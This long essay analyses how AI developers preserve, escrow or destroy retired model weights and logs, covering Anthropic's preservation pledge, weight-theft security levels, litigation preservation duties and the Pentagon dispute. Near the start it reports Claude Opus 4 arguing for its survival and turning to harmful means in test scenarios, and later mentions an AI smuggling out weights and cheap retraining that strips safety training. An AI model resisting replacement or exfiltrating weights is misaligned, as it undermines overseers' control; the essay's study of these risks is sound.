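On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (Anthropic, 2025) gives four reasons. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. Preservation might also make models less likely to resist being replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival and turned to harmful means when it had no ethical ones left. The last and most speculative reason is that models might have interests that matter morally.

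Haggstrom recalls in *On model weight preservation* that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then quickly restored it after a public outcry. OpenAI could restore the model because it still had the weights.

Haggstrom takes the models' possible welfare seriously but rejects the argument about resistance. He argues that if people must adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should not have deployed it. The programmer Simon Willison dismisses concern for the models' preferences as science fiction, but fully supports archiving weights. People can therefore favour preservation without agreeing about what a model is.

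Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them and keeps the transcripts with the weights. It acknowledges that a model's answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the interviewer, so these interviews are weak evidence of what a model wants. Even if models have interests, copying their weights as widely as possible may not serve those interests. One researcher reported that Claude Opus 3 worried about people making corrupted versions of it and preferred trustworthy stewards to public release.

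Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company is not committing to do the same for every model because the cost of serving old models grows roughly in line with their number.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights depends on the company's survival. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but objected that nobody would take over if the company failed. He suggested arranging for others to keep the weights until it was safe to release them. Anthropic's announcement describes what the company intends to do but gives outsiders no say. It also leaves out who holds the keys, whether anyone tests the stored copies, and how a court or researcher could ask to use one.

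Mowshowitz had seen nothing comparable from other developers, and none of the leading ones seems to have matched the promise since. The closest OpenAI has come may be Sam Altman's April 2025 social media post saying the company would keep GPT-4's weights on a special hard drive for future historians. The post covered only that model and set no terms. Publishing weights, as Moonshot AI does, also preserves them because anyone can keep a copy.

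### The danger in every copy

Someone who steals a model's weights can cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Meta model for less than $200. Retraining a frontier model would cost more, but still a small fraction of what it cost to build.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer that holds weights. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a developer at that level could probably stop. The budgets below are the study's assumptions about what that attacker might spend on one operation.

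| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

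In 2024 the RAND team thought SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in 2026 is still a draft, so the field has not finished defining SL5.

Developers disclose little about how well they protect their model weights. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company specifically. Those protections roughly meet SL3, except against the most difficult insiders. Security has probably improved since then, but no leading developer seems to have published an independent audit showing that it meets SL4 or above.

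Retired weights are easier to protect than weights in service because they don't have to be available to answer customers' requests. A developer can store them on an encrypted drive in a vault, disconnected from every network, which rules out most remote attacks. Insiders and burglars remain a danger. The vault helps only if the developer also deletes the copies on ordinary servers.

Governments can demand whatever a developer keeps. The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic concerned a model in service, but a government could also want a retired model, especially if it had fewer built-in restrictions than its successors.

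Haggstrom thinks the weights of some models should be deleted. He imagines a developer shutting down a model after people discover, months after its release, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, since a thief might take them or an AI might smuggle them out. He considers this plausible enough that Anthropic should not have promised to keep its models' weights with no exception for dangerous models.

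But the same model would be unusually important to study, because investigators would want to know how the safety tests had missed the danger. A reader of Haggstrom's essay proposed keeping such weights in an offline, maximum-security facility for a limited time and then deleting them. This would answer most of his objection if the facility could withstand an attack by a state. Judging by the RAND levels, few private companies could build one without help.

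### How courts examine models without taking them

When a court lets experts read source code on an isolated computer, the owner usually keeps that computer in a locked room. The experts can take notes and request a limited number of printed pages. A protective order forbids them to use what they learn outside the case.

OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement in 2024 for authors who were suing it. They could inspect its training data on an offline computer at its San Francisco office, but could not bring in phones or recording devices. The *New York Times* searched the data on two virtual machines that OpenAI supplied. That November, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the newspaper's search results. They recovered much of it but lost the file names and folder structure, so the newspaper's experts had to redo a lot of work. If a neutral party ran such machines and kept backups,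 an accident would do less damage and tampering would be harder.

Testing a model can be expensive for the opposing party in a lawsuit, even when both sides agree to it. In 2024 OpenAI proposed to give the *Times* $15,000 worth of queries and share the cost of any more, but the newspaper estimated that it needed $800,000 worth at retail prices. An expert who received the model's probabilities could learn the same thing from far fewer queries.

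A party that asks for more than supervised testing has to explain why it needs more. In 2025 Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that the exclusive deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out xAI's chatbot, Grok. They demanded OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have integrated several chatbots. OpenAI had already supplied technical documents about the relevant interfaces. It also offered to agree that neither side would rely on proprietary source code, or to give up any argument, based on the code, that integration was infeasible.

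Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused the demand on 22 January 2026. He found that the code had no bearing on whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and that even if it had been relevant, producing it would have been out of proportion to the needs of the case. Ray wrote that a party seeking material this sensitive must first show that it has tried to get the information in other ways, which X and xAI had not done.

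His order covers source code, but the same reasoning would make weights very hard to obtain. An opponent would first have to show that it had tried documents, queries and supervised tests and still could not answer its question. No American court seems to have ordered a developer to give a closed model's weights to the other side.

Courts have ruled on what weights contain without such a transfer. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, inferring this from their answers to simple prompts. The same month, but in a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion, the High Court in London held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the images used in training. Those weights were already public. These cases suggest that courts need someone to be able to run an old model far more often than they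 need to have its weights transferred.

### Claude on classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 under an arrangement that splits control of the model between Anthropic and the customer. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, and the lawsuits that followed produced unusually detailed evidence about what a vendor can do after delivering a model.

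Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it had no such access, and the government offered nothing to rebut it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's role is to supply the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that:

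- Anthropic cannot open, change or shut down the deployed model.
- It cannot read the Pentagon's prompts.
- A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot intervene.
- Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare is purely a contract term, which the company has no technical means of enforcing.

The deployed weights do not change by themselves. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

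The dispute then turned to future models. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which heard a separate challenge, asked whether Anthropic could affect its models, or updates to them, before delivery as well as after. In May 2026 Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that the Pentagon would soon need a new model, and that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). Fortune (2026) reported that in July government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not properly evaluate them.

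This worry has some basis, because a model could have learned behaviour that the tests fail to trigger. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque model. In the government's view, Anthropic differed from other developers in that the Pentagon did not trust it.

The two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no sound basis for thinking Anthropic would do so. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

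On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law at issue covers any person who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as such manipulation, even without a bad motive. Judge Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only subversive or deceptive acts.

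The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided on the request by early December.

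### Who gains when the vendor has no access?

The Pentagon gained the most from Anthropic's lack of access. In February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Anthropic could not have cut off the deployed model during those months. The Pentagon could also keep its prompts secret from a company it was fighting in court.

Anthropic's inability to interfere with its model after delivery helped it in court in California but not in Washington, where the majority focused on its power to train the model before delivery. A company that makes its own models cannot give up that power. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a military cannot base its plans on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. National Law Review warns that the Washington ruling could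 also apply to ordinary suppliers, such as a software company that can push updates or suspend an account for non-payment.

The Pentagon can reduce its dependence on any one vendor's future models by buying from several. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that by 1 May 2026 it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for AI on classified systems. The Pentagon also wants contractors to grant it the rights to modify military AI systems with or without their help, as *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) describes. A government that had both the weights and the right to retrain them would no longer need the vendor's updates and could remove the vendor's built-in restrictions.

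Investigators could be worse off. Suppose Claude had misidentified a target and people had died. To reconstruct the error, an investigator would need the prompts and risk scores held on government systems, as well as Anthropic's knowledge of how it had trained the model. Anthropic has promised to preserve models that it releases publicly or puts to significant internal use. That promise might not help, because the Pentagon used special models called Claude Gov, and it is unclear whether they fall into either category.

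### Orders to destroy models

Some authorities have demanded that companies delete models instead of preserving them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models that it had built from customers' photos without proper consent. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. The FTC reached similar settlements with the weight-loss company WW in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, but none of these cases involved a frontier model.

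In one of the cases against OpenAI, the *New York Times* has asked the court for a much larger order, to destroy GPT models that incorporate its articles. American copyright law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies, so the request depends partly on whether a model counts as a copy, which the Munich and London courts disagreed about. In Europe, the board that coordinates data protection regulators advised in 2024 that regulators may order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data.

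A developer that used unlawful copies will not necessarily be ordered to destroy its models. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 required it to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but not its models.

A sworn statement like Everalbum's would be poor proof that a frontier model had been deleted, because many forgotten copies may exist. The developer might also have delivered a copy to a classified network, where it could not delete the file or check that someone else had. A customer may have trained another model on the first one's answers, and that second model would retain some of what the first had learned even after every copy of the first was gone.

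Escrow adds one more copy to destroy, but its location is known. The deposit becomes unreadable once two trustees in a 2-of-3 scheme, or three in a 3-of-5 scheme, erase their shares. A single trustee who refuses therefore cannot prevent destruction, but two careless or corrupt trustees in a 2-of-3 scheme could destroy evidence that a court still needs.

If a copy of the model later turned up on someone's server, anyone could compute its hash and check it against the trustees' record to show that it was the banned file. A retrained copy would have a different hash, so investigators would have to compare the two models' weights or behaviour.

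If one case required a model's destruction while another needed it as evidence, a court could order the developer to delete its copies and let trustees keep the last one until the second case ended. The developer would immediately lose the commercial benefit of the unlawful data, and litigants in the second case could still test the model.

### Comparing the ways to hold retired weights

The table assumes that the developer has deleted its other copies of the retired model, except where it is the custodian.

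| | Developer alone | Independent trustees | A government | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Depends on one company's security | A thief needs the file and enough key shares | Potentially strong security, but a very attractive target | No risk, unless someone already has a copy |
| Loss | One company's mistake can be final | Tolerates the loss of some shares | One agency's mistake can be final | Certain |
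| Misuse by the state | The state has to compel or pressure the developer | The state has to compel several trustees | The state can run or retrain the model without asking | Impossible |
| Evidence | Available, but under the control of a possible defendant | Available to either side under agreed rules | Available, unless the state is involved or keeps it secret | Only logs, documents and earlier test results |
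| Company failure | A buyer may get the weights, or they may disappear | The deposit can survive | The copy survives | Nothing remains to protect |

Company failure can greatly increase the risk of losing the weights. In the earlier illustration, a single holder had a 5% chance of losing its key. Suppose the developer also has a one-in-five chance of failing while people still need the model, and that the weights disappear in half of such failures. The total risk of loss rises to 14.5%. For 2-of-3 trustees who do not depend on the developer's money, it stays at 0.73%. The encrypted file must survive too, but the trustees can store it in several places because it is useless without the key.

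A failing company could also sell the weights. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a court approved the sale of its business, including data about roughly 15 million customers, for $305 million. The buyer was a non-profit led by the company's co-founder, and it promised to keep the existing privacy policies. An AI company's creditors might prefer the highest bidder for its old models, although the US government could block some foreign buyers. An escrow agreement should therefore state what happens in a bankruptcy and who pays the trustees afterwards. Settling this while the developer is solvent would be safer, because a bankruptcy court might treat the deposit as an asset belonging to the creditors.

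Governments have lost dangerous files before, even though they have the resources to protect weights against other governments. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used one of them, EternalBlue, and disrupted hospitals in Britain and computers around the world. Frontier weights held by a government would be at least as attractive to thieves. A government with a copy could also use it for purposes that nobody outside could see, and the Claude case shows that a vendor can do little about this once it has delivered a model.

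Destruction gives the best protection against theft and misuse but permanently rules out any new test. That is a serious loss for an ordinary retired model, but it may be justified for an exceptionally dangerous one unless the trustees can protect it against a state. The case for destruction weakens with time, because a thief gains little from an old model once anyone can download an equally capable one. Until then, trustees could require more approvals to open a dangerous model than an ordinary one. They could also review each deposit every few years and destroy it if the danger of keeping it outweighs its likely usefulness.

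## When does the choice have to be made?

A company may generally destroy its own records until it has reason to expect a lawsuit or investigation in which they would matter. It then has a legal duty to preserve them. Anyone who wants to make old logs or retired weights unrecoverable has to do so before that duty arises, and the date is often clear only in hindsight.

### Lawful and unlawful deletion

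Companies delete records to save storage, to limit what a thief could take, and sometimes to keep information from opponents and the government. American law ordinarily tolerates all three motives. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court said that retention policies, which companies create partly to keep information from others, are "common in business." In *Micron Technology v. Rambus* (2011), Judge Linn added that courts are unlikely to punish a company for deleting records on a regular schedule adopted long ago for general business reasons.

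A lawful deletion schedule can become unlawful when a lawsuit requires the company to keep its records. For years Google's internal chat tool deleted many messages after 24 hours by default. When Epic Games and others sued over Google's app store, the company left employees to decide which chats to save. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had let chats disappear to keep them out of the case. The judge told the jury it could assume the missing messages were unfavourable to Google, and the jury found for Epic.

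Federal judges handle lost electronic data under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which has applied in its current form since December 2015. The rule does not create the preservation duty, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains. The duty comes from earlier court decisions, and the rule governs what happens when a company breaches it. A judge has to establish three things:

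1. The company lost data that it had a duty to preserve.
2. It lost the data because it failed to take reasonable steps.
3. Nobody can restore the data or replace it from another source.

If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may then do only what is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss or barring the company from using certain evidence. If the company intended to deprive the other side of the data, the judge may presume that the data was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the whole case against the company.

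Gross negligence is not enough for these heavier penalties. The committee's notes, reproduced in the e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, explain that data lost through carelessness might have helped the party that lost it. A judge who finds intent does not also have to find prejudice.

No court seems to have applied the rule to key destruction in an AI case, but it probably would apply, because destroying the key makes the information unreadable even though the encrypted file survives. A company that erased the key to a customer's logs might escape sanctions if the customer had kept a readable copy. But it could not replace a retired model's weights by training another model. The rule protects only relevant data. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) describes a 2025 ruling in the OpenAI copyright litigation that some missing chat logs were irrelevant, so the rule did not apply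 to their accidental loss.

Destroying records can also be a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation or a bankruptcy case faces up to 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have begun, because the statute also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter (FindLaw, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*). The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, likewise covers an "actual or contemplated investigation".

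An engineer who runs the usual nightly deletion without any such purpose does not commit this offence. An executive might commit it by ordering the engineer to erase the keys a month early after hearing that a federal agency is about to investigate.

### How courts date the duty

The duty to preserve evidence begins when a reasonable company in the same position would have foreseen litigation. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019), an influential guide by lawyers and judges, sets the threshold at a "credible probability" of a lawsuit or investigation. A formal complaint meets it, as does a specific threat from a lawyer whose client has sued others on similar grounds, but a vague rumour does not. A credible news report of a coming government investigation can also trigger the duty, as can an event that usually leads to lawsuits, such as a plane crash.

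Two courts can disagree widely, as the case of the memory-chip designer Rambus shows. In early 1998, Rambus began planning to sue manufacturers that it believed were using its inventions. On a lawyer's advice, it also adopted a document policy, which it presented to staff in slides headed "BEFORE LITIGATION". That July it erased all but one of 1,269 email backup tapes. The remaining tape helped to prove the date of an invention. In August 1999 it held a "shredding party" and destroyed 300 boxes of documents. It sued the first manufacturer in January 2000.

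A federal judge in California ruled that Rambus's document shredding was lawful because the company had not truly contemplated litigation until negotiations failed in November 1999. A Delaware judge considered the same events and found the shredding unlawful, because the duty to preserve documents had begun by December 1998 at the latest. In 2011 the appeals court upheld the Delaware finding on this point. Judge Linn rejected Rambus's argument that litigation had to be imminent, and noted that preparing the shredding had been one of the company's official goals for "litigation readiness". Both trial judges eventually penalised Rambus.

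An AI developer is more often the defendant, and Linn accepted that a defendant has less control over whether a lawsuit happens. But the developer's own documents can still determine when the duty begins. The Sedona Conference cites a case in which a retailer's internal policy on reporting accidents helped show that it expected lawsuits after them. If a developer's incident manual requires staff to call the lawyers whenever an agent breaks into an outside system, the duty probably begins with the break-in. Courts also generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the duty may begin as soon as an engineer finds the problem.

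Judges disagree about whether lawsuits against other companies trigger a duty to preserve evidence. In 2009 a court in Utah held that similar litigation elsewhere in the industry had triggered the duty many years before anyone sued the defendant. In 2018 a Florida court rejected that reasoning in a case involving the maker of the drug Abilify. Under the Utah court's reasoning, every chatbot developer may have had to consider preserving logs once the first families sued over a death.

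### Is a much-sued company ever free to delete?

A large AI developer may face several lawsuits at any time, but each one requires it to preserve only the relevant records. Courts do not expect a big company to keep every email and backup tape. The duty to preserve records ends when the case does, unless the same records are relevant to another case. The Sedona Conference advises companies to plan how they will lift each legal hold.

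A judge can narrow the duty to preserve logs before a lawsuit ends. The lawsuit against OpenAI was still going on when an October 2025 agreement let the company resume deletion. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan note in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the agreement also excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain.

A developer's freedom to destroy keys depends on the kind of record. Consumer chats can be relevant to claims about copyright, privacy, injury and consumer protection, so overlapping freezes may cover nearly all of them. OpenAI could hardly have destroyed the keys to its old consumer chats safely at any time since the *New York Times* sued in December 2023. The publishers' pending motion for sanctions shows that opponents will readily challenge even routine losses. A developer has far more freedom over the working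 copies of a research model that it never released and that nobody has complained about.

The duty to preserve still applies when a company chooses software that deletes automatically. In January 2024 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission updated their standard demands to cover tools with disappearing messages, and warned that failing to preserve such messages could lead to obstruction charges. Katten thinks the same reasoning extends to AI tools, although the agencies did not mention them. A company that had adopted a 30-day deletion schedule in good faith would still have to pause it for relevant logs.

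If a service never stores data, there is no deletion to pause. A company that moved its customers to zero data retention during a lawsuit would take a larger risk, because the judge might see the change as a way to avoid the duty to preserve evidence.

### Why waiting is a gamble

A company that can open a record now can later destroy every copy of its key. After that, nobody can read the record unless the user still has a key and cooperates. A company that waits therefore keeps both options, but only until a preservation duty arises. The duty comes without warning, and from then on the company may not destroy the key.

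Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a duty arises covering a particular set of records. The chance that the company is still free to destroy them after n years is 0.8^n:

| Years of waiting | Chance that no duty has arisen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

A company that plans to decide in three years therefore has about an even chance of having its choice limited by a court first. The 20% is only an illustration. The true figure is probably much higher for a leading developer's consumer chats and may be lower for an obscure old model. The table also leaves out the chance that a freeze will end.

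By the same arithmetic, deleting logs on a short schedule is better than destroying them all at once later. At a 20% annual chance of a preservation duty, a log kept for 30 days has a 1.8% chance of coming under that duty before its deletion date, and a log kept for 180 days has about a 10% chance. A company that deletes a little every day will complete most of its planned deletions, and a freeze will cover only a limited amount of data.

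Keeping different records separate helps too. If a company has five kinds of log, each with an independent 20% risk of coming under a duty to preserve it within a year, the chance that none of them does is 33%. If all five share one key and one deletion job, a duty covering any of them stops the deletion of them all. With separate keys, the company can still delete four of the five on schedule, on average.

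### Apple's choice before San Bernardino

In September 2014, Apple released iOS 8, an iPhone operating system that tied the encryption of the phone's data to the owner's passcode. Apple announced that it was no longer "technically feasible" for it to answer warrants for that data (Fortune, 2014). Timberg (2014), in *Apple Will No Longer Unlock Most iPhones, iPads for Police*, called this an "engineering solution to a legal quandary". According to MacRumors' *Apple's Dispute With the FBI Over Encryption Dates Back* (2016), Apple had given the FBI an early copy of iOS 8 so that the bureau could study how it would affect investigations.

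By October 2015, 90% of Apple's devices ran iOS 8 or later, and Apple told a federal court that it could not open them. It could still open the other 10%, so for those it had to rely on legal arguments and on the argument that opening them would damage its brand (MacRumors, *Apple Reiterates Inability to Unlock iOS Devices Running iOS 8 or Higher*, 2015). When the court order over the San Bernardino phone came in February 2016, Apple had been unable to read such phones for 17 months, so nobody could plausibly accuse it of destroying evidence in that case.

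The government told the court that Apple had refused out of concern for its "business model and public brand marketing strategy", the Los Angeles Times (2016) reported. It also argued that Apple "retains the technical ability to comply", in a filing quoted by NPR (2016). Apple had given up access through the passcode early but could still sign new phone software, and the government's order targeted that ability.

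An early choice protects only the records and access routes it covers. Apple had also left iCloud, its online storage service, out of the 2014 change, so it still held keys to the San Bernardino phone's backups there. It gave investigators the backups it had, the latest from about six weeks before the attack.

### Apple's retreat in Britain

Apple closed much of the iCloud gap in December 2022 with Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that means only the user holds the keys to backups, photos and notes. Britain then served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order that can require a company to maintain access. The notice covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

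In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order as Britons Lose Access* explains that these users get Apple's standard protection, under which Apple holds the keys to their backups and can answer valid legal requests. Apple avoided building a secret way into users' data worldwide, but British investigators gained much of the access they wanted to future British customers' data. Those customers also lost protection against thieves and hackers.

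Apple said it could not switch the feature off for people who had already turned it on and would have to ask them to do it themselves. The government could change what happened to future data, but existing backups stayed unreadable without their owners' help.

Britain dropped the worldwide demand after the United States objected, and later issued a notice limited to British users. Judges dismissed Apple's first legal challenge on a technicality in autumn 2025. Figueiredo (2026) pointed out in *End of Apple's UK encryption dispute sheds little light* that this left companies with little guidance on how far such notices can go. Apple brought a second challenge in July 2026. On 19 November, the tribunal that hears these cases ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm the notice's existence. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor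 order* reports that the feature is still unavailable in Britain and that a final hearing should follow in 2027.

### Lavabit's choice under an order

Lavabit, the email service that the FBI ordered to surrender its keys in 2013, had made part of the choice early by storing paying customers' email so that reading it required the customer's password. But customers sent those passwords to Lavabit encrypted with the same key that protected all its traffic, so anyone with that key could capture them.

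By the time the FBI asked for the traffic key, Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, could not lawfully destroy it. He closed the service that August, which kept future messages out of the FBI's reach, but users lost their email accounts without warning. A design that never exposed passwords to the server would have left him much less to hand over.

### Should a company commit early?

An early commitment is more credible. A court is less likely to suspect a schedule that predates the dispute, and users have more reason to believe a promise made before the company had something to hide. The company also doesn't yet know whom the rule will help. Rambus told its staff to destroy old documents but to look for helpful ones to keep. A rule that applied equally to all records would have prevented this selection.

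Deciding early also spares the company from deciding under pressure. Levison faced a daily fine, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with export controls, which is too little time for most companies to design a sound key system.

The best argument for waiting is that nobody knows what future investigators will need. A developer that destroyed a chatbot's weights in 2023 could not have known that families would later want to test how it responded to people in distress. The law is also changing, so a deletion schedule that is lawful today could breach a logging rule that takes effect next year.

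A no-recovery design also raises a problem of fairness, because the private company that adopts it decides what the public may later learn about the company's own conduct. The people its model may harm have no part in that decision. A short retention period can treat all lawsuits alike and still favour the company in all of them, because the company is usually the defendant.

A design meant to defeat foreseeable court orders can also provoke legislators, though the results have varied. After the San Bernardino dispute, two US senators drafted a bill that would have made companies provide readable data, but it did not become law. Australia passed a law in 2018 that lets authorities require providers to give technical help, but not to build a systemic weakness into their encryption.

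A company's stated reasons affect that risk. The UNC School of Government's *Is Apple Intentionally Crippling Law Enforcement Access to Digital Evidence?* observes that Apple's pride in being unable to answer warrants made blocking the police seem like its purpose, but also gives the opposing view that Apple was trying to keep everyone out. An AI developer that erased its agents' logs and then could not explain a serious break-in would give legislators a strong reason to require developers to keep logs.

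On balance, the case for settling the rules early is stronger than that for destroying everything early. A company can set its schedules and choose its key holders now, while keeping records that have high future value and dangers it can control.

### What an advance decision has to settle

The decision should list each kind of record separately, along with its backups, search indexes and keys. For weights, it should also cover training checkpoints and compressed versions. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product.

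Each kind of record needs a retention period, a start date for that period, and a written business reason. If a rule says "Retired weights, five years" and the developer withdraws a model from customers but still uses it internally, it is unclear when the five years start.

Whoever makes the choice must also decide who holds the keys and who replaces a holder who dies or resigns. Even if trustees hold the keys, the developer may have legal control over the deposit and may have to tell the trustees to preserve it. Trustees should therefore check for a legal hold before they erase any key share on schedule.

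There should be a list of which requests count. A final court order is an easy case. The harder ones are an informal letter from an agency, a foreign order that conflicts with local law, and a freeze request from a victim who cannot yet prove a claim. Someone needs the authority to decide these harder cases within hours.

To protect users, a company might leave an instruction to erase all keys if it fails, but the instruction would take effect just when a bankruptcy case was pending or expected. Anyone who carried it out to obstruct that case could face prosecution under section 1519. It is safer to move the keys to independent trustees while the company is solvent. A sale agreement should require the buyer to keep applying the old rules to records made before the sale.

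A change of government raises a similar difficulty. Trustees who destroyed a deposit because they distrusted a new administration might be obstructing its investigation. They could instead agree, before any request arrives, to require more approvals or to spread the shares across more countries.

One lawyer should be able to pause deletion immediately. Because destruction is permanent, shortening a retention period or erasing a key early should require several approvals and a delay of, say, 90 days, ending with a check for any duty to preserve the data.

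Finally, the company has to rehearse both recovering and destroying records. ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, describes how the medical device maker Medtronic moved an email archive of more than a billion records to a new system. When lawyers later ran broad searches, some or all of the data from twenty people was missing. In a recovery drill, staff who did not build the system would try to find and open a randomly chosen record. In a destruction drill, the company would erase the key to a set of invented records, and an outside team would try to recover the records from backups and spare devices.

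The company should also measure how long it takes to stop deletion. If logs are deleted after 30 days and stopping deletion takes six weeks, every log that existed when the duty arose will be gone by then.
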